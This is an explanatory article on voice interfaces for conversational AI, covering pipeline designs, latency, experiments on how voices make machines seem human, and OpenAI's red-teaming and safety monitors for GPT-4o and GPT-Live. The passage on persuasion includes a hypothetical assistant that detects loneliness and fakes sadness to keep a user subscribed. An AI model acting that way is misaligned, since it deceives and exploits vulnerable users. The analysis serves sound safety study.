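# Voice interfaces for conversational AI: persuasion, emotional attachment and vulnerable users

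## How spoken conversation with an AI system works

A voice interface for conversational AI lets a person speak to a chatbot and hear its answers. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation piece by piece, generates the answers. Older voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa waited for a wake word, matched a short request to a fixed set of functions and read out a reply. Current systems can talk at length about almost anything, through a phone app, a telephone line or a toy. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

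Typed chatbots already persuade people, and some users become emotionally dependent on them. Users who are lonely, ill, old or very young may be especially vulnerable to harm. Speech adds voice, tone and tempo to the words. How this affects the risks depends partly on a system's design, because systems differ in what they detect in the user's speech and in how expressively they can speak.

### Tone and timing in human talk

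Linguists call the pitch, pace, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech "prosody". Depending on its prosody, the word "fine" can express agreement, a complaint or a warning.

People also time their turns closely. A turn is one speaker's contribution, from a single word to a long story. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken worldwide. Speakers of all ten avoided talking over each other and kept the silences between turns short. The mean gap before the answer to a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second), with Japanese speakers fastest at 7 ms and Danish speakers slowest at 469 ms, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. A newer study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*,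 found an average of only 59 ms. In the laboratory, people need 600 ms or more to name a picture. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* makes the usual inference that listeners start planning their answer while the other person is still talking, with some caveats about comparing laboratory tasks with conversation.

### The chain: recognition, language model, synthesis

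The first ChatGPT voice mode used three models in sequence, an arrangement engineers call a cascade, and many telephone agents still work this way. A speech recogniser turns the user's audio into text, while a small program detects whether the user has finished speaking. The language model then writes a reply, much as it would to a typed message, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. In current cascades the stages overlap, so the synthesiser can begin before the language model has finished writing.

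The recogniser passes on only words, not prosody, so "I'm fine" reaches the language model as the same text whether the user laughed or sobbed. The synthesiser adds prosody to the reply, which may sound warm, but it works from the reply's text and has no information about how the user sounded. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that GPT-4, when used in such a chain, missed tone, multiple speakers and background noise, and could not laugh, sing or express emotion.

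The recogniser's mistakes can also make the language model's replies wrong. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, compared two chains with GPT-Live, OpenAI's current voice model, in simulated calls about freight rates. In one recorded line, a haulier says "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The recogniser in the chains usually missed the "five hundred". Twelve of the chains' replies showed which figure the agent was using, and 11 of those used the wrong one. GPT-Live showed which figure it was using in seven replies, and all seven were correct.

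### Speech-to-speech models

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, without turning speech into text and back as separate steps. Language models work on tokens, which for text are words or parts of words, so sound has to be turned into tokens too. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Kyutai, describes one way to do this. A codec, a program that compresses audio, cuts speech into steps of 80 ms and encodes each step as eight tokens. The first token mainly captures what the speaker says, and the other seven capture how it sounds. A second of speech becomes 100 tokens, compared with three or four if the same speech is written as text. The model, also called Moshi, predicts the next audio tokens as a text model predicts the next words, and the codec turns them back into sound. Moshi also predicts the text of its own reply just ahead of the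 matching audio, which noticeably improved the language and factual accuracy of its speech.

Speech models can now take in prosody and produce it, but how well they use it is less certain. *TASTE2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report on another experimental speech model, discusses an earlier test that kept the words the same and varied only the tone of voice. Models could detect the tone and still fail to adapt their answers to it. For output, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes how developers can control an agent's tone, pace and style through written instructions. This kind of control is uneven in experimental models. When Chen and colleagues asked their own model for particular deliveries, it could produce fast speech, but its control of emotion depended on the training method and its control of the other features was weak.

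A system can process sound directly and still require the user to take turns with it. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a speech-to-speech feature that OpenAI released in 2024, waits for the user to stop speaking before it replies. It treats silence as the end of the user's turn, so a pause for thought or a passing noise can make it reply too early.

### Full-duplex models

A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people can on a telephone call. Moshi does this with two parallel streams of audio tokens, one for the user and one for itself. Every 80 ms, it takes in the user's latest tokens and produces its own, which decode to near silence when it isn't speaking. It doesn't need a separate detector for the end of a turn. It learned its timing from recordings, including 2,000 hours of telephone conversations with each speaker on a separate channel. GPT-Live, which replaced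 Advanced Voice Mode as ChatGPT's default in July 2026, is also full-duplex.

These models take in and produce prosody, as other speech-to-speech models do, but they also receive the user's hesitations as they happen and can wait before speaking or come in early.

In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that full-duplex models are substantially worse than turn-based ones at reasoning and following instructions. They attribute much of this to training a model on what to say and when to say it at the same time, often with recordings of casual chat. Training the timing separately, on short stretches around turn changes and interruptions, improved the model's timing without weakening its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-Live instead passes harder questions to a text model in the background and speaks the result.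 In the freight calls, the background model worked from a transcript, so the user's tone may again be lost on the questions that need the most thought.

### A timing example

If someone asked a friend, "Is the pharmacy still open?", the friend would begin to answer about 200 ms after the last word.

A well-tuned chain takes longer to reply than a person, who typically leaves a gap of about 200 ms. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which concerns voice agents in health care, gives typical figures: 150 to 300 ms to detect the end of the turn and finish the transcript, a target of about 500 ms for the language model to start its reply, and 100 to 200 ms for the synthesiser to produce sound. The user therefore hears something after 750 to 1,000 ms, roughly four to five times the human gap. ChatGPT's original chain averaged 2,800 ms with GPT-3.5 and 5,400 ms with GPT-4.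 OpenAI reported an average of 320 ms for GPT-4o, a speech-to-speech model. Moshi's theoretical minimum is 160 ms, two of its 80 ms steps, and its developers report 200 ms in practice.

Those are developers' figures, and users may wait much longer. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the delay at the listener's end. A program played the same recorded lines to all three systems, in 77 calls each, and noted when the substance of the answer began. GPT-Live took 2,445 ms. Its own timestamps showed about 800 ms, close to the figure OpenAI publishes, and most of the rest was the time the audio took to pass through the network and OpenAI's service. One of the chains, which ran on the same computer as the test program, took 2,616 ms, too close to GPT-Live's time to establish a difference. In all three systems, the agent also had to look something up or check a price before many of its answers, which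 added about a second.

Chen and colleagues timed the ordinary phone apps in March 2026, asking each app five questions of different lengths. The averages were 1,370 ms for ChatGPT, 2,310 ms for Grok and 4,032 ms for Google's Gemini Live. Five questions per app is a very small sample, but none of the averages is near 320 ms.

| System | Design | Delay | Who measured, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
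| People, ten languages | – | 208 ms | Stivers and colleagues, on video recordings |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4, before GPT-4o | chain | 5,400 ms | OpenAI, company average |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, before GPT-4o | chain | 2,800 ms | OpenAI, company average |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | speech-to-speech | 320 ms | OpenAI, company average |
| Moshi, 2024 | full-duplex | 200 ms | Défossez and colleagues, developers' figure |
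| ChatGPT app, March 2026 | speech-to-speech | 1,370 ms | Chen and colleagues, on a phone |
| GPT-Live, 2026 | full-duplex | 2,445 ms | Popoca Moran and colleagues, listener's end |
| Two chains, 2026 | chain | 2,616 and 3,090 ms | Popoca Moran and colleagues, listener's end |

Other comparisons favour the newer designs more clearly. In *Conversation Coach* (2026), a system for rehearsing difficult conversations at work, the median delay on the server was 1.4 seconds with a speech-to-speech model and 4.2 seconds with a chain. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), whose tasks require the system to call other software, a chain took 10.1 seconds to finish and the fastest speech-to-speech system took 4.3 seconds. The newer designs are usually faster, but the difference depends on the chain, the network and the task. Part of the impression of speed comes from fillers. In the freight calls, GPT-Live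 often opened with "mm" or "let me check", and its first sound of any kind came 471 ms before the faster chain's.

### Interruptions and "mhmm"

Défossez and colleagues cite an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the time people spend talking. Some of it is interruption, where the listener wants the turn and the speaker should stop. Much of the rest consists of backchannels, short sounds such as "mhmm" or "yeah". *Timing in Conversation* explains that listeners use these to encourage the speaker to carry on. A system that reacts to any sound from the user will confuse the two.

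A chain can handle interruptions fairly easily. When the detector picks up the user's voice, the software stops playback and discards the unplayed audio. Backchannels, such as a murmured "ok", are harder to handle. With their standard settings, the two chains in the freight study stopped at 47 of 50 backchannels. GPT-Live stopped at 20 of 29, but it also paused in 13 of 29 comparison moments when nobody spoke, so the backchannels may not have been the cause. In one of the chains' calls, the haulier had asked for 18,000 pesos and murmured "ok" over the first words of the agent's lower offer. The haulier heard only the beginning of the agent's message, but the chain recorded all of it, including a final question asking whether they had a deal. The language model treated "ok" as the answer and registered an agreement at 16,500. Agreements followed a stray "ok" in 5 of the chains' 30 calls and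 in none of GPT-Live's 15, though these numbers are small.

Systems now produce backchannels as well. GPT-Live says "mhmm" or "got it" while the user talks, which OpenAI says lets the user know it is following along. Such sounds are fair evidence of attention when a person makes them, but a developer can set how often a machine does. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) trained a full-duplex model to follow written instructions about how many backchannels and interruptions to produce. A developer who wants a product to seem more attentive could ask for more backchannels.

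### What changes for someone used to typing

A person who types to a chatbot can reread its answers on the screen and check them against earlier ones, while a caller on a telephone line has to rely on memory. The ChatGPT app shows a transcript of spoken conversations, but the transcript is tidied. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software sorts overlapping speech into separate messages, and why a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily get its own message. A written transcript also doesn't preserve how the assistant sounded.

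Typing gives people time to think. They can leave a message half-written for ten minutes without seeming rude, whereas in conversation even a second of silence is long. Listeners also have to follow spoken answers at the speaker's pace. It seems reasonable to expect that people reflect less in spoken conversation, though experiments would have to measure how much less. Design can reduce the pressure to respond quickly. According to OpenAI, the language-teaching company Speak found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than earlier turn-based systems did.

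Speech leaves the hands and eyes free. OpenAI mentions people who chat during their commute or have ChatGPT tell bedtime stories, when typing would often be awkward or impossible. Long calls are also technically easy, because when a conversation outgrows GPT-Live's working context, OpenAI's servers prepare a condensed version and switch to it without interrupting the audio. This removes obstacles to longer use, but usage data would be needed to show whether people use voice for longer.

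A person's voice reveals more than their words. A stranger on the telephone can often tell a child from an adult, and may notice that someone is tearful, drunk or short of breath. In a chain, none of this information reaches the language model, although the company that runs the service still receives the audio and could analyse it separately. A speech-to-speech model receives it with every sentence, and the user has no easy way to hold it back. Such signals could help a system detect distress, but could equally help it find moments when the user is vulnerable. Emotion detection in Gemini Live figures in the lawsuit Gavalas v. Google.

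### Dependence, persuasion and manipulation

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It can be brief and half-joking, as when a driver pleads with an old car to start, or sincere, as when a user believes that a chatbot worries about her overnight. A voice that sighs and says "mhmm" plausibly makes the sincere belief easier to hold.

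Emotional dependence is feeling that one needs the chatbot and becoming distressed when it is unavailable. OpenAI's documents call this "emotional reliance". Heavy use alone is not dependence. For example, someone who practises Spanish with a voice assistant for an hour a day, but doesn't mind when the service is down, is not dependent on it. A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, isolation or crisis makes them more likely than average to be harmed by a conversation. Some of these conditions are temporary, so a person may be vulnerable one month and not the next.

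Persuasion is a change in belief, attitude or choice caused by a message or conversation, whether or not the means are fair. Manipulation is influence that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. One conversation can involve both, because persuasion is defined by its effect and manipulation by its method.

A woman who tells a voice assistant that she wants to cancel her subscription might hear, truthfully, that the yearly plan would cost her less than the monthly one. If she then decides to stay, the assistant has persuaded her with a claim she can check. The assistant might instead detect loneliness in her voice and reply, with a catch in its own, that it will miss her. If she stays, this is also persuasion. But the reply is manipulative even if she cancels, because it fakes a feeling and exploits her loneliness.

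## Experiments on hearing a voice instead of reading words

A sigh or a catch in the voice moves a listener only if she takes it as a sign that someone is thinking or feeling. Years before chatbots could hold a spoken conversation, psychologists tested whether speech gives that impression. They had some people listen to a message and others read the same words.

### Guessing who wrote a script

In *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley asked people to judge whether a human or a computer had created a speech. Some participants read the speech and others heard an actor read it aloud. Those who heard it were more likely to say that a human had created it, whether or not one had. Watching the actor in a silent video with subtitles didn't have this effect, and neither did hearing a reading with little variation in pace and intonation. The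 effect therefore seems to depend on prosody rather than on sound alone.

The experiments suggest that an expressive voice can mislead people who have to guess whether a speaker is human, as they might on an unexpected phone call. They don't show whether a voice changes anything for people who already know they are talking to an AI, as anyone who opens ChatGPT's voice mode does.

### Judging an opponent's mind

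People often assume that those who disagree with them are less intelligent or less reasonable. *The Humanizing Voice* (Schroeder, Kardas and Epley, 2017) tested whether hearing an opponent's voice instead of reading their words weakens that assumption. In each of four experiments, six to ten people explained their views, and several hundred online participants each heard or read one explanation. The participants then rated the speaker on two scales from −3 to 3, with the average person at 0. One scale mostly concerned thinking, such as whether the speaker seemed rational and adult. The other mostly concerned warmth, including whether the speaker seemed "mechanical and cold, like a robot".

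The speakers in the first experiment held strong views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Participants who disagreed with a speaker gave the speaker an average thinking score of 0.63 after listening and 0.06 after reading a transcript. The two averages were about half a standard deviation apart (d = 0.55), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Adding video to the sound made no significant difference.

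Few people write the way they talk, so a transcript may be an unfair comparison. In the second experiment, during the 2016 US presidential primaries, the researchers therefore asked voters to both speak and write about their preferred candidate. The written statements did not score better than the transcripts by a statistically significant margin. The third experiment used the same design on the weekend before the election.

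| Experiment | Raters who disagreed with the speaker | Comparison | Thinking, d | Warmth, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Polarising issues | 178 | audio and transcript | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 2. Primaries | 395 | voice and text | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 3. Presidential election | 565 | voice and text | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 4. Primaries, with synthetic voices added | 428 | speaker's own voice and transcript | 0.34 | no significant difference |

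Among raters who already agreed with the speaker, voice had no significant effect in the first experiment, raised only the thinking score in the second and raised both scores in the third. In the fourth, the transcript received the highest warmth score. This inconsistency matters for chatbots because they tend to agree with their users, so a friendly chat with one is more like these cases than like an argument with a political opponent.

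### Bonds by phone and by text

In *It's Surprisingly Nice to Hear You*, Kumar and Epley (2021) asked 200 people to predict how it would feel to get back in touch with an old friend by phone or by email. The participants expected a call to create a stronger bond, but they also expected it to be awkward and said they would rather write. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to call or email. The callers reported a stronger bond than the emailers and no more awkwardness.

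In another experiment, strangers asked each other personal questions by text chat, audio or video. Those who talked felt closer to each other than those who typed, even without video, although participants had predicted that the medium would make little difference.

If people make the same error with AI systems, a user who switches from typing to talking may not foresee how much closer the conversation will feel. But the people in these experiments were talking to other people, who could be touched or embarrassed in return, and the old friends already shared a past. Calls differ from emails in pace as well as tone, because each person can respond at once to what the other has just said. Spoken and typed chats with an AI system also differ in both ways, so some of the effect could carry over without any mutual feeling. The experiments can't separate the effects of tone, pace, mutual feeling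 and a shared past.

### How natural the voice has to sound

In their fourth experiment, Schroeder and colleagues ran the transcripts from the primaries through an online text-to-speech program, using a female voice called "Alice" and a male voice called "George". One group of participants heard the speakers' own voices, another heard the synthetic voices, and a third read the transcripts.

Participants who disagreed with the speaker gave the speaker average thinking scores of 0.66 for the real voice, 0.49 for the flat synthetic voice and 0.28 for the transcript. The score for the synthetic voice didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The warmth scores were 0.37 for the real voice, 0.41 for the transcript and −0.04 for the synthetic voice, which was significantly lower than both.

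The researchers then analysed the recordings. Pitch varied about twice as much in the real voices as in the synthetic ones. Pauses took up 61 per cent of the real recordings and 38 per cent of the synthetic ones, although the software counted every moment without a detectable pitch as a pause, which would include consonants such as "s". Both features statistically accounted for part of the difference in how human the speakers seemed. However, there were only 16 recordings, and the two features were so closely correlated that the researchers couldn't tell which of them mattered.

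The participants were rating the voter whose opinions they heard, not Alice or George. The researchers had also told them that "someone" had read the transcript aloud. The experiment therefore shows how a poor synthetic voice affects people's impression of an absent person, not how they judge a machine that speaks on its own behalf.

Alice and George were also far less expressive than current systems, some of which can laugh and change their tone on request. If varied pitch and pausing make the source of a voice seem more human, current voices should do this more than those two did. This prediction is reasonable but rests on a small set of recordings and needs to be tested with current voices. If it holds, developers could add hesitations to make their systems seem more human, as they already can with backchannels.

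### Voices that people know to be synthetic

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, spent much of his career studying how people treat machines. He and his colleagues argued that "computers are social actors," meaning that a few social cues are enough to make people respond to a machine with the habits they use with one another, even when they know it isn't a person.

In an early test of gender stereotypes, Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use computers with voice output and removed every suggestion of gender except the voice. The participants applied all three stereotypes under study, although nobody had deceived them about the source of the voices.

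Jones and Zellou report a different result in a later paper, *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*. An app with commercially available synthetic voices taught 85 American participants facts about love and relationships and about computers and technology. The tutor's accent, native or non-native, affected how participants responded to it socially, but its gender did not. Jones and Zellou adapted the earlier design rather than copying it exactly, so the newer voices, the app or a change in attitudes could explain the difference. Chance could also have produced the original result, which came from only 40 people.

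People also respond to the personality that a synthetic voice suggests. In *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?*, Nass and Lee (2001) used clearly computer-generated speech on a website selling books. Introverted and extroverted participants each heard either an introverted or an extroverted version of the voice. They recognised its personality and preferred the voice that matched their own. They also liked the book reviews and the reviewer more when the voice matched. Psychologists call this preference *similarity-attraction*. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites a similar finding that drivers liked and trusted an in-car voice assistant more when its personality matched theirs.

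These experiments are better evidence about AI voices than the guessing task is, because the participants could tell that they were hearing a machine. They show that people can respond socially to a voice without mistaking it for a human one. But the results described here all come from comparing one voice with another, not with silent text. They are therefore evidence that the choice of voice matters, but much weaker evidence of how much a voice adds to a typed chatbot.

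Purington and colleagues (2017), in *"Alexa is my new BFF"*, analysed 851 customer reviews of Amazon's Echo smart speaker. More than half of the reviewers used the name Alexa, yet most referred to the device with pronouns for objects, such as "it". Using the name is weak evidence of anthropomorphism on its own, since owners normally have to say it to wake the device.

Reviewers who personified the Echo more also tended to describe more sociable uses of it and to be more satisfied. Reviews can't show which came first, and people who enjoy a product may write about it more affectionately. Reviewers who mentioned living with others were more likely to personify the device than those who mentioned living alone. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that people personify a speaker because they lack company, although reviewers may not be typical owners.

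### Pauses as a sign of listening

Timing can make even a text-only chatbot seem more human. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate pauses in a typed chat. They first studied ten videos of real or simulated counselling sessions and classified 289 moments by how the counsellor timed a response. The counsellors answered direct requests for advice at once, but waited two or three seconds before asking someone to clarify a vague remark. When a client was in intense distress, the silence could last up to 16 seconds.

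The researchers built these patterns into a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. For each message, the software chose one of eight responses, each with its own timing. Two researchers later checked its choices and agreed with 86 per cent of them.

Fifty people took part, half talking to the pausing chatbot and half to one that replied as soon as it could. Each participant read a short story about someone with a problem, then played that character while talking to the chatbot for at least ten minutes. Everyone did this twice, once with a career problem and once with a relationship problem.

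The pausing chatbot scored higher for human-likeness, smoothness and interactivity in both conversations. In the career conversation, it also scored higher for listening (5.74 against 5.05 on a seven-point scale) and for affective trust, the sense that it cared (5.45 against 4.73). Neither difference was statistically significant in the relationship conversation. Trust in the chatbot's competence didn't differ significantly in either conversation.

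Some participants compared the silences to a breath or a friend's touch. Others found them irritating or suspected a fault. One thought a slow AI system hadn't "even put in the effort".

The design makes it hard to attribute the results to the pauses alone. During some pauses, the status bar displayed messages that the assistant was "reflecting quietly" or "in holding space", while the other chatbot displayed only "Thinking..." and "Answering...". The two chatbots also had different instructions for writing replies. For a user in great distress, the pausing version began with a breathing exercise. Jiang and colleagues compared the meaning of the replies with a language-processing program and found no significant difference between the groups, but such a comparison can miss a gentler tone. Several questions also asked directly about the chatbot's "response pace", which may have encouraged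 participants to read meaning into it. With 25 people in each group and 12 comparisons on the main ratings, the weaker results could easily be due to chance.

Despite these problems, the study is relevant to measuring the effect of voice. Changes in timing, labels and wording made the chatbot seem more human, even though participants knew it was a chatbot and never heard it speak. An experiment comparing a voice group with a text group would therefore have to keep the delays and wording the same to attribute any difference to sound.

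The result may not transfer to speech. Jiang and colleagues warn that users can mistake three seconds of silence on a voice call for a connection error or find it socially awkward, whereas a status bar can explain the wait on a screen. A spoken agent can instead signal attention with backchannels, which made users feel heard in earlier voice-agent studies that the researchers cite.

### From seeming human to attachment

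People can find an agent humanlike without becoming attached to it, just as they may find a telephone salesman entirely human and still want to end the call. Attachment would develop only if the impression of a mind led to a feeling of closeness, and that closeness lasted.

One possible route is self-disclosure. According to social penetration theory, people grow closer as they exchange personal information. In the pausing study, participants whose chatbot paused used more emotional words and more words such as "I" and "my" than those with the faster chatbot. However, these were total counts, and the pausing group also took more turns, so longer conversations may explain part of the difference. The pausing group's individual messages were slightly longer, at about 20 words against 18, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants were also playing a role, which makes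 their disclosures a doubtful measure of intimacy.

The affective trust ratings are closer to attachment, since they covered whether the chatbot seemed kind and whether the user could talk to it freely. They rose significantly in the study's conversation about careers but not in the one about relationships, even though the chatbot seemed more human in both.

Kumar and Epley found that people formed closer bonds through voice than through text, but they studied interactions between people. Emotional dependence takes time to develop, so neither their measure nor a rating taken after ten minutes with a chatbot can detect it. An experiment on dependence has to follow people over time, as OpenAI and MIT did when they assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks.

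## ChatGPT's voice mode: the risks OpenAI tested for, 2024 to 2026

Before it had any results from that trial, OpenAI warned in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August 2024, that people might become attached to ChatGPT's voice. In a system card, a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. GPT-4o was the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covered the full-duplex models that replaced it.

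In 2024, OpenAI had a precise test for voice imitation but none for emotional reliance. By 2026 it was also scoring its models on emotional reliance, and its new main model did no better than the old one in conversations taken from real use.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o

Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, tried to provoke GPT-4o into harmful behaviour. They spoke 45 languages between them. The first ten tested early versions in single exchanges. By the last of four phases, 65 testers were holding real-time conversations through the iPhone app. OpenAI turned some of the problems they found into tests it could repeat and score.

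OpenAI also used a speech synthesiser called Voice Engine to read its many written safety tests aloud to GPT-4o, then graded the words of the model's spoken replies. By this measure, the model was almost as safe in speech as in text, avoiding unsafe content in 93 per cent of audio cases and 95 per cent of written ones.

OpenAI acknowledged that test prompts read by a synthetic voice may not represent the intonation, background noise and overlapping talk of real use. Grading only the words also ignores delivery, so a reply such as "I'll be here whenever you need me" would get the same mark whether the model said it briskly or tenderly. The testers saw anecdotal signs that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety training less effective, and OpenAI listed this as a problem it was still working on.

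OpenAI did treat sound as a danger in itself in one area, erotic and violent speech. It blocked requests for such speech because hearing it "may be more evocative or harmful" than reading it, though the filter checked a transcript of the user's request.

### The warning about emotional reliance

During early testing by outside red teamers and people in internal trials, OpenAI noticed some using language that might indicate a bond with the model. The only remark it quotes is "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought the remarks seemed harmless, but wanted research with more varied users over longer periods.

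These remarks were a good reason to investigate, but they are thin evidence of attachment and can't show that voice causes it. OpenAI didn't report how many people made them, or whether people typing to the same model made them too. The sentence it quotes could also have been a joke, or simply meant that the testing was about to end.

OpenAI also argued that audio makes talking to a model more like talking to a person, which may encourage people to anthropomorphize it, and that a humanlike voice may make people more likely to trust false statements. A model that also remembers personal details and completes tasks could make users depend on it. Some might then need less human company, which OpenAI thought could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

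OpenAI also wondered whether long use of GPT-4o might change what people consider normal in conversation. The model lets users interrupt whenever they like, which would be rude between people.

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI reports no measurement of emotional reliance and no safeguard against it, and commits only to studying it further. OpenAI did test persuasion, in an experiment with more than 3,800 people, and rated the risk from GPT-4o's voice as low.

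### Voice imitation and the "Sky" dispute

A speech-to-speech model can in principle speak in any voice, including one it has just heard. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o accidentally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI was also concerned about deliberate imitation, which could help people commit fraud or spread false information.

OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices, made with actors. It added a separate program that checks the voice while the model is speaking and ends the conversation if the voice no longer matches the chosen preset. In OpenAI's tests, this program caught every "meaningful" deviation. About 4 per cent of its alarms were false in English, and about 5 per cent in other languages. OpenAI warned that the program might end more conversations than necessary in other languages.

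This safeguard has the best evidence behind it of any in the 2024 card. The failure it guards against is easy to define, a program can detect it in a few moments of sound, and OpenAI measured how often the program was right, none of which is true of emotional reliance.

However, the program can't tell whether an approved voice resembles someone who never agreed to it. In May 2024, a week after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, the actor Scarlett Johansson said publicly that Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, sounded eerily like her. Johansson had played an AI system that a man falls in love with in the 2013 film *Her*. She said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. OpenAI withdrew the voice, but said that it belonged to another actress, whom it had cast before approaching Johansson, and that it had never intended a resemblance.

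### What the model may infer about a speaker

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for guesses that sound alone can't support, such as how intelligent a speaker is or what religion they follow. Accent and nationality are more plausible inferences, so it trained the model to answer questions about them cautiously, for example by saying that someone sounds British. An early version handled such requests correctly in 60 per cent of cases and the released version in 84 per cent.

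OpenAI also trained the model not to identify people by their voices. The model correctly refused in 98 per cent of test cases, up from 83 per cent. It still had to answer harmless requests, such as naming Abraham Lincoln as the source of a famous line that a stranger reads aloud. Its success rate on these rose from 70 to 83 per cent.

In all these tests, someone asks the model what it can tell from a voice. A user in distress is unlikely to ask that, but a tearful voice might still change the model's responses, for better or worse, without the model ever mentioning it.

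OpenAI compared the model's safety behaviour across different voices and found no variation. It used 27 recorded voices of men and women from many countries, plus three of ChatGPT's own voices. This tests whether the safeguards work for people with different accents, but not whether they work equally well for someone who sounds calm and someone who sounds desperate.

### The campaign to keep Standard Voice Mode

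In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Standard Voice Mode, an older system that chained three models together, the following month. Users protested on social media and in the company's own forum. Many found the older voice warmer and its answers fuller, and disliked Advanced Voice Mode's chirpy manner. OpenAI relented in September and kept Standard Voice Mode available while it worked on the complaints.

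The protest complicates the idea that more realistic speech produces more attachment, because these users were defending the slower system, which discards the user's tone of voice. They may have valued the wording and length of its replies, or a voice they were used to. They were also a self-selected group, and annoyance at losing a favourite feature is not the same as emotional dependence. But the protest was a public sign to OpenAI that some people cared a great deal about which voice they talked to.

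### GPT-Live: one model talks while another works

OpenAI's stated aim for GPT-Live was to make working with AI "as fluid and responsive as working with another person", and it criticised its own earlier designs for stilted answers and rigid turns. OpenAI also has a commercial reason for the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026), the company sees it as a step towards a future in which people mainly use AI by talking to it.

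GPT-Live passes hard questions to a text model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. If a user asks whether a delayed train will still make its connection, GPT-Live can keep talking while the text model searches, then work the answer into the conversation. Subscribers using the larger voice model, GPT-Live-1, could choose how long the text model spent reasoning, while GPT-Live-1 mini, the default for free users, always used the quick version.

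OpenAI says that using two models lets it replace the text model with a newer one without rebuilding the voice model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that GPT-Live-1, with the text model reasoning at length, scored 84.2 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3 per cent for Advanced Voice Mode. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the scores were 75.2 and 0.7 per cent.

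The split between the voice and text models also affects safety. OpenAI says that work the voice model delegates to the text model reflects the text model's safety training. It describes delegation as a way to handle searches, difficult reasoning and complex tasks. Someone talking about a lonely weekend needs none of these, so the voice model presumably answers by itself. If so, the voice model's training matters most in the conversations where emotional reliance is most likely to develop.

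OpenAI had people compare how natural the new and old systems felt, and how well the interaction flowed, in conversations lasting five to ten minutes. Participants preferred GPT-Live-1 to Advanced Voice Mode 75.7 per cent of the time, and the mini model 69.2 per cent of the time. Naturalness and flow make a voice assistant easier to use but could also make it harder to give up, and preferences after such short conversations aren't enough to tell the two effects apart.

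### Stepping in while the model is speaking

In a typed chat, software can check a reply before displaying it or remove it soon afterwards. Speech can't be taken back once the listener has heard it, and at an ordinary speaking pace even a one-second check may let two or three words through.

GPT-Live's safety software therefore monitors both the user's speech and the model's output throughout the conversation. When it detects possibly unsafe content, it can steer the model towards a different answer or interrupt it mid-sentence. It can also play a spoken safety message or show sources of help on the screen. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. For voice, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing procedure for conversations about self-harm, including its offer of expert-vetted crisis helplines.

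Ending a call with a user in crisis stops a model that may be making matters worse, but the user may feel hung up on at the worst possible moment. How well the safeguard works depends on when the software acts and what it offers the user first. OpenAI's card gives no figures for how quickly the software steps in, or how often it misses a dangerous exchange or interrupts a harmless one.

OpenAI trained the model to behave in age-appropriate ways with teenagers. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can turn voice off. They may also receive an alert if a conversation contains signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. OpenAI describes these alerts in its announcement but not in the system card. They can help only if the accounts are linked and the system recognises the signs.

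Red teamers tested the voice models with all the surrounding safety software switched off to see what the models' own training achieved. They ran the first round before GPT-Live had received any safety training, and two more as OpenAI improved it. Their tests included childlike voices, scams, manipulation and distorted audio.

OpenAI's testing priorities had changed since 2024. The early model already followed the company's policies on voice cloning and impersonation, so OpenAI concentrated on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. It reports that later rounds of testing showed its fixes to be "robust", but gives no numbers.

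Persuasion received less attention in the GPT-Live card than it had in 2024, when it was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe dangers from advanced models. The card lists three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It reports no experiment like the 2024 one on voice and political opinion, so it does not show whether a full-duplex voice persuades people more than GPT-4o's did.

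### The scores for emotional reliance

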